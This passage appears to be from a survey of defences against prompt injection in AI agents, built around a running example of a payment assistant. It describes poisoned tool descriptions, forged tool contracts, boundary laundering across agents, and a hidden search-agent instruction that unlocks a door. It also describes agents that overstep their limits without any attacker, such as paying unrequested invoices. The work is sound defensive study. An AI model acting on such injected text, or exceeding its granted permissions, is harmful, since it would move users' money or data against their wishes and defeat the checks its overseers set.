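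Removing groups of passages would reveal the problem, but the number of possible groups grows quickly, exceeding a million for twenty passages. Kim and colleagues suggest approximate group tests as future work. They argue that real attacks usually depend on one decisive passage, and their tests on AgentDojo support this for multi-step attacks. Those tests don't show what happens when an attacker deliberately repeats the decisive passage.

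AgentSentry is less vulnerable to simple repetition because it removes all the quoted instructions at once. If the audit quotes both emails, the payment disappears in replay 2. If it quotes only one, the payment remains and looks as though Ana wanted it.

The user's request and the untrusted content can also each be enough to cause a call. Suppose Arden's email asks for payment of order 118, which Ana has already requested. The model might propose call 1 even without her request, so MELON could wrongly treat it as an attack. AgentSentry would allow it, because the model would still propose the call with the email's instruction removed.

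### Reading the model's attention

Removal tests need extra model runs. An alternative is to use signals from the run that produced the tool call. Most language models use attention, which gives numerical weights to earlier parts of the text as the model computes each new piece. A passage that gets a lot of weight while the model writes a tool call may have influenced the call.

*MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to detect poisoned tool descriptions. Agents often load descriptions from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. A malicious supplier can use a harmless-looking tool's description to instruct the agent to read a secret file before creating a directory. The agent then reads the file with a different, legitimate tool. The poisoned tool never runs, so a record of tool calls and their results wouldn't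 show it as a cause.

MindGuard divides the context into the user's request and each tool. It filters out words that attract a lot of attention whatever the model is doing, then adds up the attention from the proposed call to each part. In a normal call, most of the remaining attention goes to the request and to the tool the agent is calling. MindGuard raises an alarm when a tool that the agent isn't calling gets an unusually large share, and names that tool as the source.

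Wang and colleagues report 94% to 99% average precision in detecting poisoned calls and 95% to 100% accuracy in identifying the responsible tool. The check takes less than a second and uses no extra tokens. These figures measure detection, so they can't be compared directly with attack success rates on AgentDojo. The check needs access to the model's internals, so only model providers and organisations that run open models themselves can use it.

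The anomaly that MindGuard looks for wouldn't distinguish between Ana's calls. An uninvoked tool has little reason to influence a payment, but a supplier's email should get a lot of attention while the assistant summarizes it. Attention is also only correlated with the decision, and Wang and colleagues treat it as a practical signal without claiming that it proves causation.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the access problem by reading attention from a small open model instead of the agent's own. It scores each word by multiplying the word's attention weight by how sensitive the output is to that weight, which approximates the effect of masking the word. The score may therefore share the removal test's weakness with repeated instructions. A small neural network then uses the scores for each passage to predict whether the output depends on that passage. The network was trained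 on labelled examples from 40 AgentDojo cases and was right 81% of the time on test data. The agent has to write a preliminary answer for this analysis before writing its final one.

### Asking another model which passages mattered

RTBAS can also use a language model as a judge. The software puts numbered markers around the passages, and the judge returns the numbers of those the agent needs for its next step. This requires one extra model run per step but no access to any model's internals.

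Both versions of RTBAS use the estimate in the same way. They combine the labels of the selected passages and hide every passage whose label is stricter than the combined label. The agent then proposes a call based on the remaining passages. If the combined label doesn't meet the tool's policy, the user has to confirm the call.

Suppose the judge selects Ana's request and the database entry as relevant to the payment. Their combined label is trusted, so the software hides the emails, and the model can't propose call 2 because it has never read about account X. If the judge also selects the emails, the label becomes untrusted and Ana has to confirm the payment. If the judge overlooks emails that the agent needs to summarise, the summary fails. The judge's mistakes, including any caused by a manipulative email, can therefore lead to extra questions or unfinished work, but they don't let the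 hidden text influence a payment.

Zhong and colleagues claim that RTBAS prevents all targeted attacks on AgentDojo with only a 2% loss of task success under attack. Several conditions apply:

- The agent used GPT-4o, and the researchers supplied the labels and policies. RTBAS treats unlabelled passages as trusted.
- "All" means all attacks that violated the policy. RTBAS missed one injection in text labelled as the user's own.
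- The 2% is relative to an undefended agent that was under attack too. Without attacks, the judge version lost 10% and the attention version 7.4%.
- The tests skipped every call that needed confirmation. Real users could have rescued some tasks by approving those calls, or approved an attack by mistake.

The results also varied widely between types of task. On the Slack tasks, which often require the agent to read a website and act on it, the agent completed only 22% with the judge and 33% with attention. On the banking tasks, the average time rose from 4.4 seconds to 9.7 with the judge and 8.7 with attention, and the cost roughly doubled in both cases.

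On a separate set of 37 privacy tasks, the judge version produced unnecessary confirmation requests in three tasks and the attention version in six. Always requesting confirmation would have produced 11 unnecessary requests. Each version missed a needed confirmation in four tasks.

Judges can also examine a run after it has finished. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which builds a graph from the agent's logs, including what the agent stored in memory and retrieved later. For each consequential call, NeuroTaint first looks for wording or meaning that matches an untrusted source. If it finds none, it removes or alters the suspected source and estimates whether the agent would still have made the call. This removal test is for cases where the source redirected the agent without leaving any text in the call, such as when a poisoned search result makes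 the agent send data to another website.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. About 92% of the influences NeuroTaint reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real influences in the scenarios. Its combined score was 0.93, compared with 0.52 for FIDES, though FIDES enforces label policies and wasn't designed to explain a call afterwards. The audit added a quarter of a second per step on average. It could help Ana's company trace a fraudulent payment to an email from last month, but it would be too late to stop the payment.

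### What an estimate can justify

An estimate is a good reason to look at a call more closely. The estimated influence on call 2 is 4.50 for the email and 0.06 for Ana, so the software could hold the call and compare the account with the order record, or ask Ana about it. A false alarm would cause a short delay or an unnecessary question.

A low score is a much weaker reason to let a payment through. Two matching emails can produce a low score, as can a scoring model that reacts differently from the agent. An audit may also fail to quote the instruction. When Zhang and colleagues tried AgentSentry on the local agent platform OpenClaw, it raised alarms in 113 of 120 attacks. In four of the seven it missed, the audit had found no passage to remove. Kim and colleagues write that CausalArmor "should not be treated as a standalone safety solution".

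Even with more accurate estimates, the software would still need a separate permission rule. If Ana asks her assistant to pay the invoice in Arden's latest email, removing either her request or the email would prevent the payment, whether the account number belongs to Arden or to a forger. AgentSentry failed in this way in a small set of attacks tailored to its design. The two attacks that succeeded presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. To approve the payment, the software would need to know which accounts Ana's company allows it to pay.

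## Fixing the plan or the limits before untrusted content is read

Ana's request and the company's records determine which payments her assistant may make, and both exist before the assistant opens any email. Some designers therefore decide at the start of a task what an agent may do, before the model has read anything an outsider could have written. They can fix the plan, so that the agent only carries out a program a model wrote in advance, or they can fix limits on the tool calls and let the agent choose its steps within them.

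### A planner that never reads the emails

FIDES took its quarantined model, which has no tools, from the dual-model pattern that the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines the pattern as also having a privileged model, which plans the work and issues the tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly.

The pattern stops an email from choosing the agent's next call. On its own, it doesn't stop an email from supplying a bad value for a call that the planner did choose, such as the account number in a payment. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds source tracking to deal with this. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design, which works in five steps:

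1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the results of tool calls in variables that the privileged model doesn't see.
3. Where the program has to make sense of free text, it passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as an amount or a summary.
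4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. CaMeL's developers call this record a capability, though it has more in common with a FIDES label than with Hardy's unforgeable reference.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the arguments and their records. If the policy forbids the call, the interpreter can block it or, as TechSpot reports, ask the user to confirm it.

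For Ana's request to pay order 118 and summarise the day's supplier emails, the privileged model might write this:

```
order = get_order(118)
pay(order.account, order.amount)
emails = read_emails(day="today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", emails)
send_email(to="Ana", body=summary)
```

The program has one payment line, and both of its arguments come from the order database. The supplier's message appears only in the variable *emails*, which is passed only to the quarantined model. The interpreter runs the same five lines whatever the message contains, so the system never has to decide whether to allow call 2. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information.

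With the plan, the model makes its choice before any email arrives, which also removes the reason the strict information rule blocked call 1. Any remaining branches are lines in a short program, and the interpreter can identify where each one begins and ends.

### When the invoices decide

Suppose Ana asks instead, "Pay the invoices in my inbox that match an order." The planner can no longer name the orders, so the program has to find them:

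```
for email in read_emails():
    invoice = quarantined_model("Get order number and amount", email)
    order = get_order(invoice.number)
    if order.unpaid and invoice.amount == order.amount:
        pay(order.account, order.amount)
```

The program now reads the email about account X, but the email has little effect. If no unpaid order is for €4,800, the condition fails. If one is, the money goes to the account in the database. Peters-Gill and colleagues write that untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes but can't add new ones.

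Emails that can determine which branch the plan takes still have some influence over payments. Anyone who knows the number and amount of an unpaid order can have it paid today rather than next month. The number of emails also determines how many times the loop runs, so two copies of one invoice could produce two payments if the database is slow to mark the order as paid. Ana has delegated these choices to her suppliers, perhaps without thinking about it. A policy against payments that depend on an email would block everything she asked for.

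A small change to the last line makes the plan dangerous. Ana didn't specify which account to use, so a planner could reasonably have the quarantined model extract the account too and write *pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)*. This program is as fixed as the first one, so control-flow integrity holds, but an attacker who copies a genuine order number and amount can still have the money sent to account X. Only the policy in step 5 can stop the payment, by requiring the account to come from the order database.

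Another advantage of the loop, which a planner might miss, is that it gives the quarantined model one email at a time, so a malicious email can falsify only its own details. If the program passed the whole inbox at once, one email could change what the model returned for all the others.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL prevents nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. They rate it well ahead of simpler defences, such as marking untrusted text or repeating the request after it, and describe the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest. One of them, Ilia Shumailov, also helped to develop CaMeL. In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67%, but their reference for it leads to a different paper, so the figure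 needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, their extension of AgentDojo to systems in which one agent gives work to others. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. They switched off all data policies for these tests, so the fixed plans achieved the reduction without step 5. For the same reason, the tests don't measure how many harmless calls realistic policies would refuse.

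Willison, who also coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years until this paper. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, are also positive but list several obstacles to using CaMeL in a large organisation:

- **Time.** Two models mean more model runs. They estimate that processing ten emails could take over ten seconds at GPT-4's speed. Newer models may be faster, but the extra runs remain. Storing plans for common requests and using ordinary parsers for data in fixed formats cut time and cost by up to half in their own unpublished tests.
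- **Policies.** Each tool needs its own policy function. With hundreds of tools, a company could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody reviews as a whole.
- **Side channels.** As with FIDES, an observer may infer a secret from what the agent does. If the program contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, whoever runs the website can count the visits. An error that occurs only for certain values gives away information too. Capping the number of repeats and returning errors as ordinary values would reduce these leaks.

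They also point out that CaMeL treats the user's own message as harmless. If Ana pastes a supplier's text into her request, the privileged model processes it as part of the instruction and may write a payment into the plan. They propose screening the request for suspicious phrases, which brings back the detectors that CaMeL was supposed to make unnecessary.

### One agent's data becomes another agent's request

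The same weakness appears when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, using GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the records through the second, had them summarised, and sent the third a message such as "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the summary.

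The first two agents kept to their plans. But the third treats whatever its caller writes as its user's request, so its planner read the injected text and wrote a program that included an extra email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" because the text loses its untrusted status as it passes between agents. They argue that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

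Protecting each agent separately still helps against some attacks. In OMNI-Leak, an earlier attack, the attacker uses public data to trick a database agent into reading a private database. With CaMeL on each agent, the attack failed in all five trials.

Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. For example, the receiving agent's planner receives the instruction "send this summary to Julie" but gets the summary only as a variable. On MultiAgentDojo, this lowered the attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.0%. The agents completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest of the five models tested.

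### Rules on tools and their arguments

Systems with fixed limits don't change how the agent plans. The model reads emails as usual, and they may mislead it, but each call it proposes has to fit a policy that the software derived from the task.

In Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), a policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a named tool and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a particular recipient or a maximum number. Without using a language model, the software checks the forbidding rules before the allowing ones and blocks any call that matches no rule.

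A language model does write the policy. It reads the user's request and the list of tools before the agent has fetched anything, and for Ana it could produce these rules:

| Tool | Allowed when |
|---|---|
| Read emails | The date is today |
| Look up an order | The order number is 118 |
| Send an email | The recipient is Ana |
| Pay | The account and amount are … |

The last rule causes trouble because Ana's request contains neither the account nor the amount. If the first policy allows payments to any account, call 2 can pass when the assistant reads the emails before it looks up the order. If the policy leaves payments out, someone has to add them later. A payment tool that took an order number instead of an account would avoid the problem, since the rule could limit payments to order 118 from the start. How easily a company can limit a tool therefore depends partly on how the tool's developers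 designed its arguments.

Progent deals with missing details by updating the policy during the task. After a tool call, a model first decides whether the policy might need to change, without looking at the result. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. Since that result may contain an injection, Progent compares the two policies before applying the change. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. An update from *P* to *P′* takes effect automatically only if

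*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a set of logical conditions has a solution, checks whether the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows, for all possible arguments. If it didn't, the change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if the new policy also removes some permissions. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

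Suppose the initial policy allows payments to any account, and the assistant starts by looking up order 118. The update then restricts payments to the stored account and €1,200, and Progent applies it without asking for approval. If the email about account X later leads the model to propose a rule for €4,800, the solver detects that the rule would expand the policy.

Automatic narrowing can also go wrong if the assistant reads the email first, because a deceived model could narrow the payment rule to account X. The set of allowed calls would shrink as required, but the rule would allow only the payment the attacker wants, and call 1 would fail.

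With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the results on AgentDojo depended on how Progent handled updates:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The first policy accounts for most of the improvement, probably because many AgentDojo requests state clearly what they need. Shi and colleagues report little change in completed tasks. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have little to do. On ASB, another benchmark of injection attacks, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

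The 1.0% comes from a setting that Shi and colleagues chose as a worst case, in which the user agrees to everything. The solver's guarantee gives no protection there, because Progent accepts every expansion it finds. The rate is low because these injections rarely deceived the policy writer, but an attacker who targeted the policy writer might succeed more often. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern, that a malicious tool result could lead the update mechanism to relax the policy.

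### Policies that only trusted context can shape

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, in which a language model writes a policy for each task without seeing untrusted text. The model sees only the user's request, the tool documentation and context that the developer has marked as trusted. It includes a human-readable reason for each rule. Ordinary software then enforces the policy and tells the agent why a call failed.

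For example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy allows sending mail only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting mail, since the task doesn't require it. The trusted list of company addresses made the recipient rule possible.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 file and email tasks with an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and averaged five runs:

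| Policy | Tasks completed out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Everything except deletion allowed | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Nothing may change | 0.0 |

Some losses came from harmless steps that the policy didn't cover. For example, the agent tried to create an empty summary file before writing to it. The policy blocked this, and the agent, which was fairly basic, couldn't find another way.

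The security test consisted of a single email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems to another employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had asked it only to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user might have wanted it. The test illustrates the idea well, but one hand-written email can't show how often attacks would succeed.

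The security of this approach depends heavily on which context the developer treats as trusted. Trusting more context allows tighter rules but gives attackers more places to hide text. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address could be long enough to hold an instruction. Their prototype trusts all file names, but a file received as an attachment might still have the name its sender gave it.

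### Permissions on resources

Progent's rules apply to particular tools, so two tools that can both delete a calendar entry need separate rules, and a browser that can click "Delete" needs another. AC4A, by Sharma and Grossman (2026), attaches permissions to the resource instead. Each permission pairs an action with a place in a hierarchy. For example, *read* with *Year(2026)::Month(June)* covers every day in that month.

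In AC4A, each application supplies a function that translates a call into the permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from these, and the call runs only if nothing remains. On web pages, AC4A hides the parts the agent has no permission for before the agent sees the page, so one grant works for both calls and clicks.

In one demonstration, an agent had to find a free day in June, book a flight and pay for it. Permission to read the June calendar didn't let it read July or add an event in June. It could search all flights but needed separate permissions to book flight DL 1847 and to read the credit card. The case studies confirm that the mechanism works, but Sharma and Grossman don't report attack success rates or task completion.

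Ana could grant permission to create a payment for order 118 if the payment service's translation function recognises orders. Limiting the amount would be harder, since Sharma and Grossman write that a condition such as "under 200 USD" is difficult to express in the current system. Permissions in their system also last until someone removes them, so an accidental repeat of call 1 would pass. Progent has a similar gap because its conditions cover a call's arguments but not how often the call has already run.

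By default, Progent blocks calls that no rule mentions, whereas AC4A leaves web page elements visible if no entry covers them. AC4A's default is practical because most of a page is headings and menus, but a redesign of the page can expose elements that an old entry used to hide. Sharma and Grossman consider the upkeep of these entries AC4A's biggest practical limitation.

### Keeping three abilities apart

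A company without the means to write rules for every task can still limit which abilities an agent has at once. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to collect private data and send it out. A single email tool can provide all three. An agent may also be able to send data out by loading an image or offering the user a link.

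Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route through which data could leave, which is a fixed limit on the agent. Users who connect tools from different suppliers don't get that protection, because no single vendor controls the combination.

Willison's rule concerns stolen data, so it doesn't quite fit call 2, where the attacker wants money. The social media company Meta published a broader version. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from an email assistant much like Ana's. In the wording that Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

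- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state or communicates externally

Ana's assistant has all three properties. To follow the rule, her company could split the request into two sessions. One would have no payment or email tool and would read the emails and show Ana a summary on screen. The other would pay for order 118 without seeing any email. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval.

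The diagram published with the rule marks every combination of two properties as "safe", which is an overstatement. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can post in public can publish something false in the company's name even without access to private data.

Google's Chrome applies a finer limit of this type to its built-in agent. For each task, Chrome separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type. A component that doesn't see web page content decides whether to add a new site. A malicious page therefore can't simply send the agent to the attacker's site, although it might still get the agent to make a harmful click on a site that the task legitimately uses.

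### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Both approaches work poorly when the content is supposed to determine what the agent does. If Ana says, "Do whatever my manager asks for in her latest email," a planner that hasn't read the email can't write the program. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this type of request a basic limitation of Conseca, because the policy writer can't predict actions that depend on text it isn't allowed to read.

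*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes several ways to restrict agents and acknowledges that the restrictions deliberately prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks. This is reasonable for an assistant that pays invoices, but less attractive for a general assistant, whose main appeal is that it can handle requests nobody anticipated.

Limits are easier to adapt than a finished program. In Progent's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Once the agent has read the list, it needs permission to read other messages and post on Slack. Progent proposes expanding the policy, and the task continues if a reviewer approves. The reviewer has to tell a colleague's to-do item from an attacker's, and the solver can't help with that.

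Other systems combine the two approaches. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, which selects permissions to cover a plan the agent has proposed. They also describe DRIFT, which sets an expected sequence of calls and constraints on their arguments but can revise both during the task. Shi and colleagues object that DRIFT relies on a language model for its policies and has no deterministic check on them. A third system Zhou and Zhang describe, Prudentia, shows the planner the policies in advance so that it can choose a plan that requires fewer approvals.

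### Harmful calls inside the limits

A call can satisfy every rule and still cause harm. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a product page that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's item from several valid options. In AC4A, permission to change one event on a certain date also lets the agent delete another event on that date. Conseca checks each action separately, so if it allows one email, it would also allow a hundred.

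A fixed plan leaves less room for this, since the attacker can't add or repeat calls. In Ana's original request, the emails can affect only the wording of the summary. But the quarantined model may follow the malicious email and write that Ana must urgently pay €4,800 to account X. Call 3 is legitimate under both approaches, and Ana might then make the payment herself. Tallam and Miller recommend scanning the agent's final output for such instructions. An on-screen label showing that the text came from a supplier would probably help too.

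### Dependence on honest tool descriptions

All of these systems depend on information about what each tool does, which usually comes from a description written by the tool's supplier. CaMeL's planner and Conseca's policy writer both treat tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description could influence the plan or the policy before the agent has read any emails. AC4A relies on the application's translation of calls into permissions. If a calendar application's translation lists only January for a call that also reads half of February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit.

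Most of Progent's failures on ASB happened because the attack tools had names and descriptions so similar to those of useful tools that the policy writer allowed them. Handwritten rules reduced the attack success rate to zero because the people who wrote them knew which tools to trust.

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, examined which part of a tool's description matters most by attacking a system called Risk-Aware Causal Gating. The system hides a dangerous tool from the agent unless the task needs it and the user has authorised it. Each tool has a "contract" that lists what it requires, what it produces, how risky it is, and what authorisation it needs. The system uses these contracts to find the lowest-cost sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal.

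Relabelling a dangerous tool as low-risk didn't work on its own. If the goal is a summary, a tool that sends email isn't part of the shortest sequence, so the agent never sees it, whatever its risk label. The attack succeeded when the forged contract claimed that the email tool could run immediately and would produce the summary by itself, which made the tool the shortest route to the goal. This worked for all the main high-risk tools in the simulation, which assumes an agent that obeys every injected instruction it can carry out.

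ContractGuard accepts only contracts with a trusted signature, compares them with a reviewed copy, and checks what each tool does when it runs. With all three measures, no attack succeeded in the simulation or with six commercial and open models, including Claude Opus 4.8. However, someone must supply the reviewed copy, and the check on a tool's behaviour acts only after the tool has run. The simulation leaves out irreversible effects, such as a completed payment.

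Ana's company should review a plug-in's description when installing it and keep using the version it reviewed. Zhou and Zhang mention ETDI, a system that supports this with signed, numbered versions of tool definitions. The signature proves who wrote a definition and that it hasn't changed, but a dishonest supplier can sign a false one.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

Fixed limits also apply when no attacker is involved. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a good flight, and the agent buys one. Another agent, asked to find room in a calendar, might delete events. AC4A handles such mistakes the same way as attacks because it checks each call only against the permissions, whatever the reason for the call.

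A check on sources would miss these cases. Suppose the assistant looks up order 118, notices that orders 119 and 120 are also unpaid, and pays all three to be helpful. Every account and amount comes from the company's own database, so a check of the value labels would pass. A removal test would show that the payments depend on Ana's request and the database, not on any email. Only a limit that names order 118 would stop the other two payments.

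CaMeL's fixed plan may not help either. The privileged model could write the extra payments into the program at the start, and the interpreter would run them as part of a trusted plan. A separate limit on the payment tool would catch them if the person or model that wrote it read Ana's request more narrowly than the planner did. If the same model writes both the plan and the limit, it may make the same mistake twice. A fixed company rule, such as a maximum number of payments per request, doesn't depend on how a model reads the request.

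## Passing permissions between agents and services

A limit on Ana's assistant does little if the assistant can pass the same task to an agent with looser limits. Many systems divide work among agents, with one for mail and another for payments. Each handover includes a request and usually some permission to carry it out.

The whole-chain check suits handovers much better than emails. When one agent delegates to another, both are principals with known permissions, and software can record the handover as it happens. The delegating agent is often still waiting for an answer, much like a caller on Java's stack.

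### The limit along a delegation path

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, give the rule for a path of any length. Suppose a task passes through *k* delegations, and delegation *j* hands over the scope *Cⱼ*, a set of permitted operations. The authority *D* of the last agent then satisfies

*D* ⊆ *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Cₖ*

so no agent can pass on more than it received.

Suppose Ana asks only for a summary of today's supplier emails. Her request grants {read, email} for this task, although she and the assistant both have the pay permission as well. The email about account X misleads the assistant, which asks a finance agent with {read, pay} to send €4,800. The sets for Ana's grant, the assistant and the finance agent give

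{read, email} ∩ {read, pay, email} ∩ {read, pay} = {read}

The finance agent is allowed to look things up for this task but not to make payments, so the permission check blocks the payment. The check doesn't need to detect that the email was malicious, or even that the assistant had read it.

The first set must be the permissions Ana granted for this task. If the software used all her permissions instead, the result would be {read, pay} and the payment would go through. The software must also keep paths separate. Ana's colleague Ben may have authorised the finance agent to make payments for a different task, but in Khan and Syed's model each request belongs to one authenticated path, so the assistant can't use Ben's permission.

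### When the finance agent uses its own credential

Now suppose the assistant makes the same request, but the finance agent presents its own credential to the payment service. That credential carries {read, pay} because the agent also pays the company's rent every month. As in the invoice case that Surapani and colleagues describe, the credential is valid, so the payment service, which never received Ana's narrower grant, sends the €4,800.

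Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, proves that better configuration can't fully solve this. The following three properties can't all hold in one system:

- The service decides from the credential and the requested operation alone, whatever request led to the call.
- Agents may hold permissions of their own alongside those they receive with a request.
- No request can cause an operation that the requester wasn't entitled to cause.

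The finance agent uses the same permission to pay the rent and to pay account X. A service that ignores which request led to each payment must therefore allow both or refuse both, and refusing both would leave the rent unpaid. Gallo gives up the first property because agents in real deployments need some permissions of their own. The service then has to check which request each payment belongs to.

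The permission sets must list what a principal may *cause*, which can differ from what she may do directly. Ana probably can't log in to the bank's transfer system, and a rule requiring that access would block every payment she asked for. Gallo also applies the distinction to Hardy's compiler. The compiler acts for itself when it writes its own statistics, so it needs no permission from the user, but it may write to a file the user named only if the user is entitled to cause that write.

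### An attack through a trusted agent

Ji and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to one another. In their scenario, a user installs a third-party web browser application that includes a search agent, whose built-in instructions the user can't see. The system already contains a trusted agent that controls the locks in the user's home.

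The search agent has no tool for opening doors, but its hidden instructions make it ask the other agents to unlock the front door whenever the user searches for something, and the lock agent does so. Ji and colleagues also found that an ordinary, non-malicious search agent could pass on the same request after reading an injected instruction in a search result. They reproduced the attacks on standard AutoGen and on a framework where agents send messages directly to each other.

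These were the researchers' own demonstrations, so they don't show how often such attacks happen in practice. The intersection rule would have stopped the demonstrated attacks, because a request to search the web doesn't include permission to unlock a door. The lock agent's software would have needed the user's original grant along with the message to apply the rule.

### Credentials that carry the limit

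*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way for a program to request a token from a token service so that it can act on someone else's behalf. The token can name Ana as its subject and the finance agent as the current actor. The actor field can contain another actor field naming the assistant, so the token can list the whole path from Ana to the finance agent.

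Under the standard, a receiving service must base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. The earlier actors in that list are "informational only". A payment service that follows the standard therefore can't refuse the finance agent just because the previous actor, the assistant, had no permission to pay. The token service must apply the intersection earlier, when it sets the new token's scope. The list is still useful to someone investigating a fraudulent payment.

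Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that token exchange doesn't define how to preserve and validate a delegation path, and they propose six ways to do so. Their proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that may change and expires within six months.

Another draft attaches details of the request to the credential. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe a short-lived signed token that accompanies a request through a company's internal services:

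1. A request arrives at the company's outer interface with an ordinary credential, such as an OAuth access token.
2. The interface sends this credential to the company's transaction token service, with the purpose and details of the request.
3. The service returns a signed token that names the user, states a narrow scope and lists details that must stay the same.
4. Each internal program sends this token along with its own calls.
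5. Each receiving program checks the signature and uses the contents to decide whether to act.

In the draft's example, the token fixes the details of an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. A token for Ana could likewise fix order 118, the amount of €1,200 and the stored account. If the payment service compared these details with the payment it was about to make, it would refuse call 2 because they wouldn't match. The finance agent couldn't change the token to make them match without invalidating the signature.

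The protection depends on who supplies the details in step 2. The token service may take them from the program requesting the token. If that program is the assistant, and it has already read the emails, it can request a token that fixes the attacker's details, €4,800 and account X. The signature would then protect those details from alteration.

The draft also lets internal programs start transactions, for instance to run a scheduled job for a user. The token service has to authorise these requests, and Ana's company should make sure the service rejects any that come from the assistant. IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), a draft extension, adds one field for the acting agent and another for the person or system that started it. An agent operating on its own may leave out the second field.

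A macaroon is a token to which its holder can add conditions, called caveats, that can only reduce what the token permits. The caveats form a cryptographic chain. For example, the assistant could add "order 118 only" to a payment macaroon and pass it to the finance agent, which could then add "before 6 p.m."

A macaroon is still a bearer credential, so anyone who has it can use it. As Gallo points out, the holder can also use it for an unrelated request unless a caveat ties it to the original one. Some other tokens work only for the holder of a particular secret key, which helps against theft but doesn't stop the rightful holder from using the token for the wrong request. Narrowing a macaroon also doesn't help if the payment service accepts the finance agent's own, broader credential as well.

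### Proof that one step continues another

Gallo's alternative makes each step prove which request it belongs to. A request starts with a set *C*₀ of operation and resource pairs, chosen from what the requester is entitled to cause. Every later step must have evidence that it continues the previous step, and its permissions must satisfy

*Cᵢ*₊₁ ⊆ *Cᵢ*

After *n* steps, *Cₙ* is therefore a subset of *C*₀. As in the history rule, a dropped permission can't return, but reading an email doesn't by itself reduce the set. In Gallo's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions to delete files. The agent may try to delete the files, but *C*₀ covers only the summary, so the deletion isn't a valid continuation.

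This first paper doesn't specify how to produce the evidence or when an agent may start a new chain from its own permissions. A finance agent that received account X in a message could present the payment as self-initiated, with {read, pay} as the starting set. Ana's chain would remain valid because it wouldn't include the payment.

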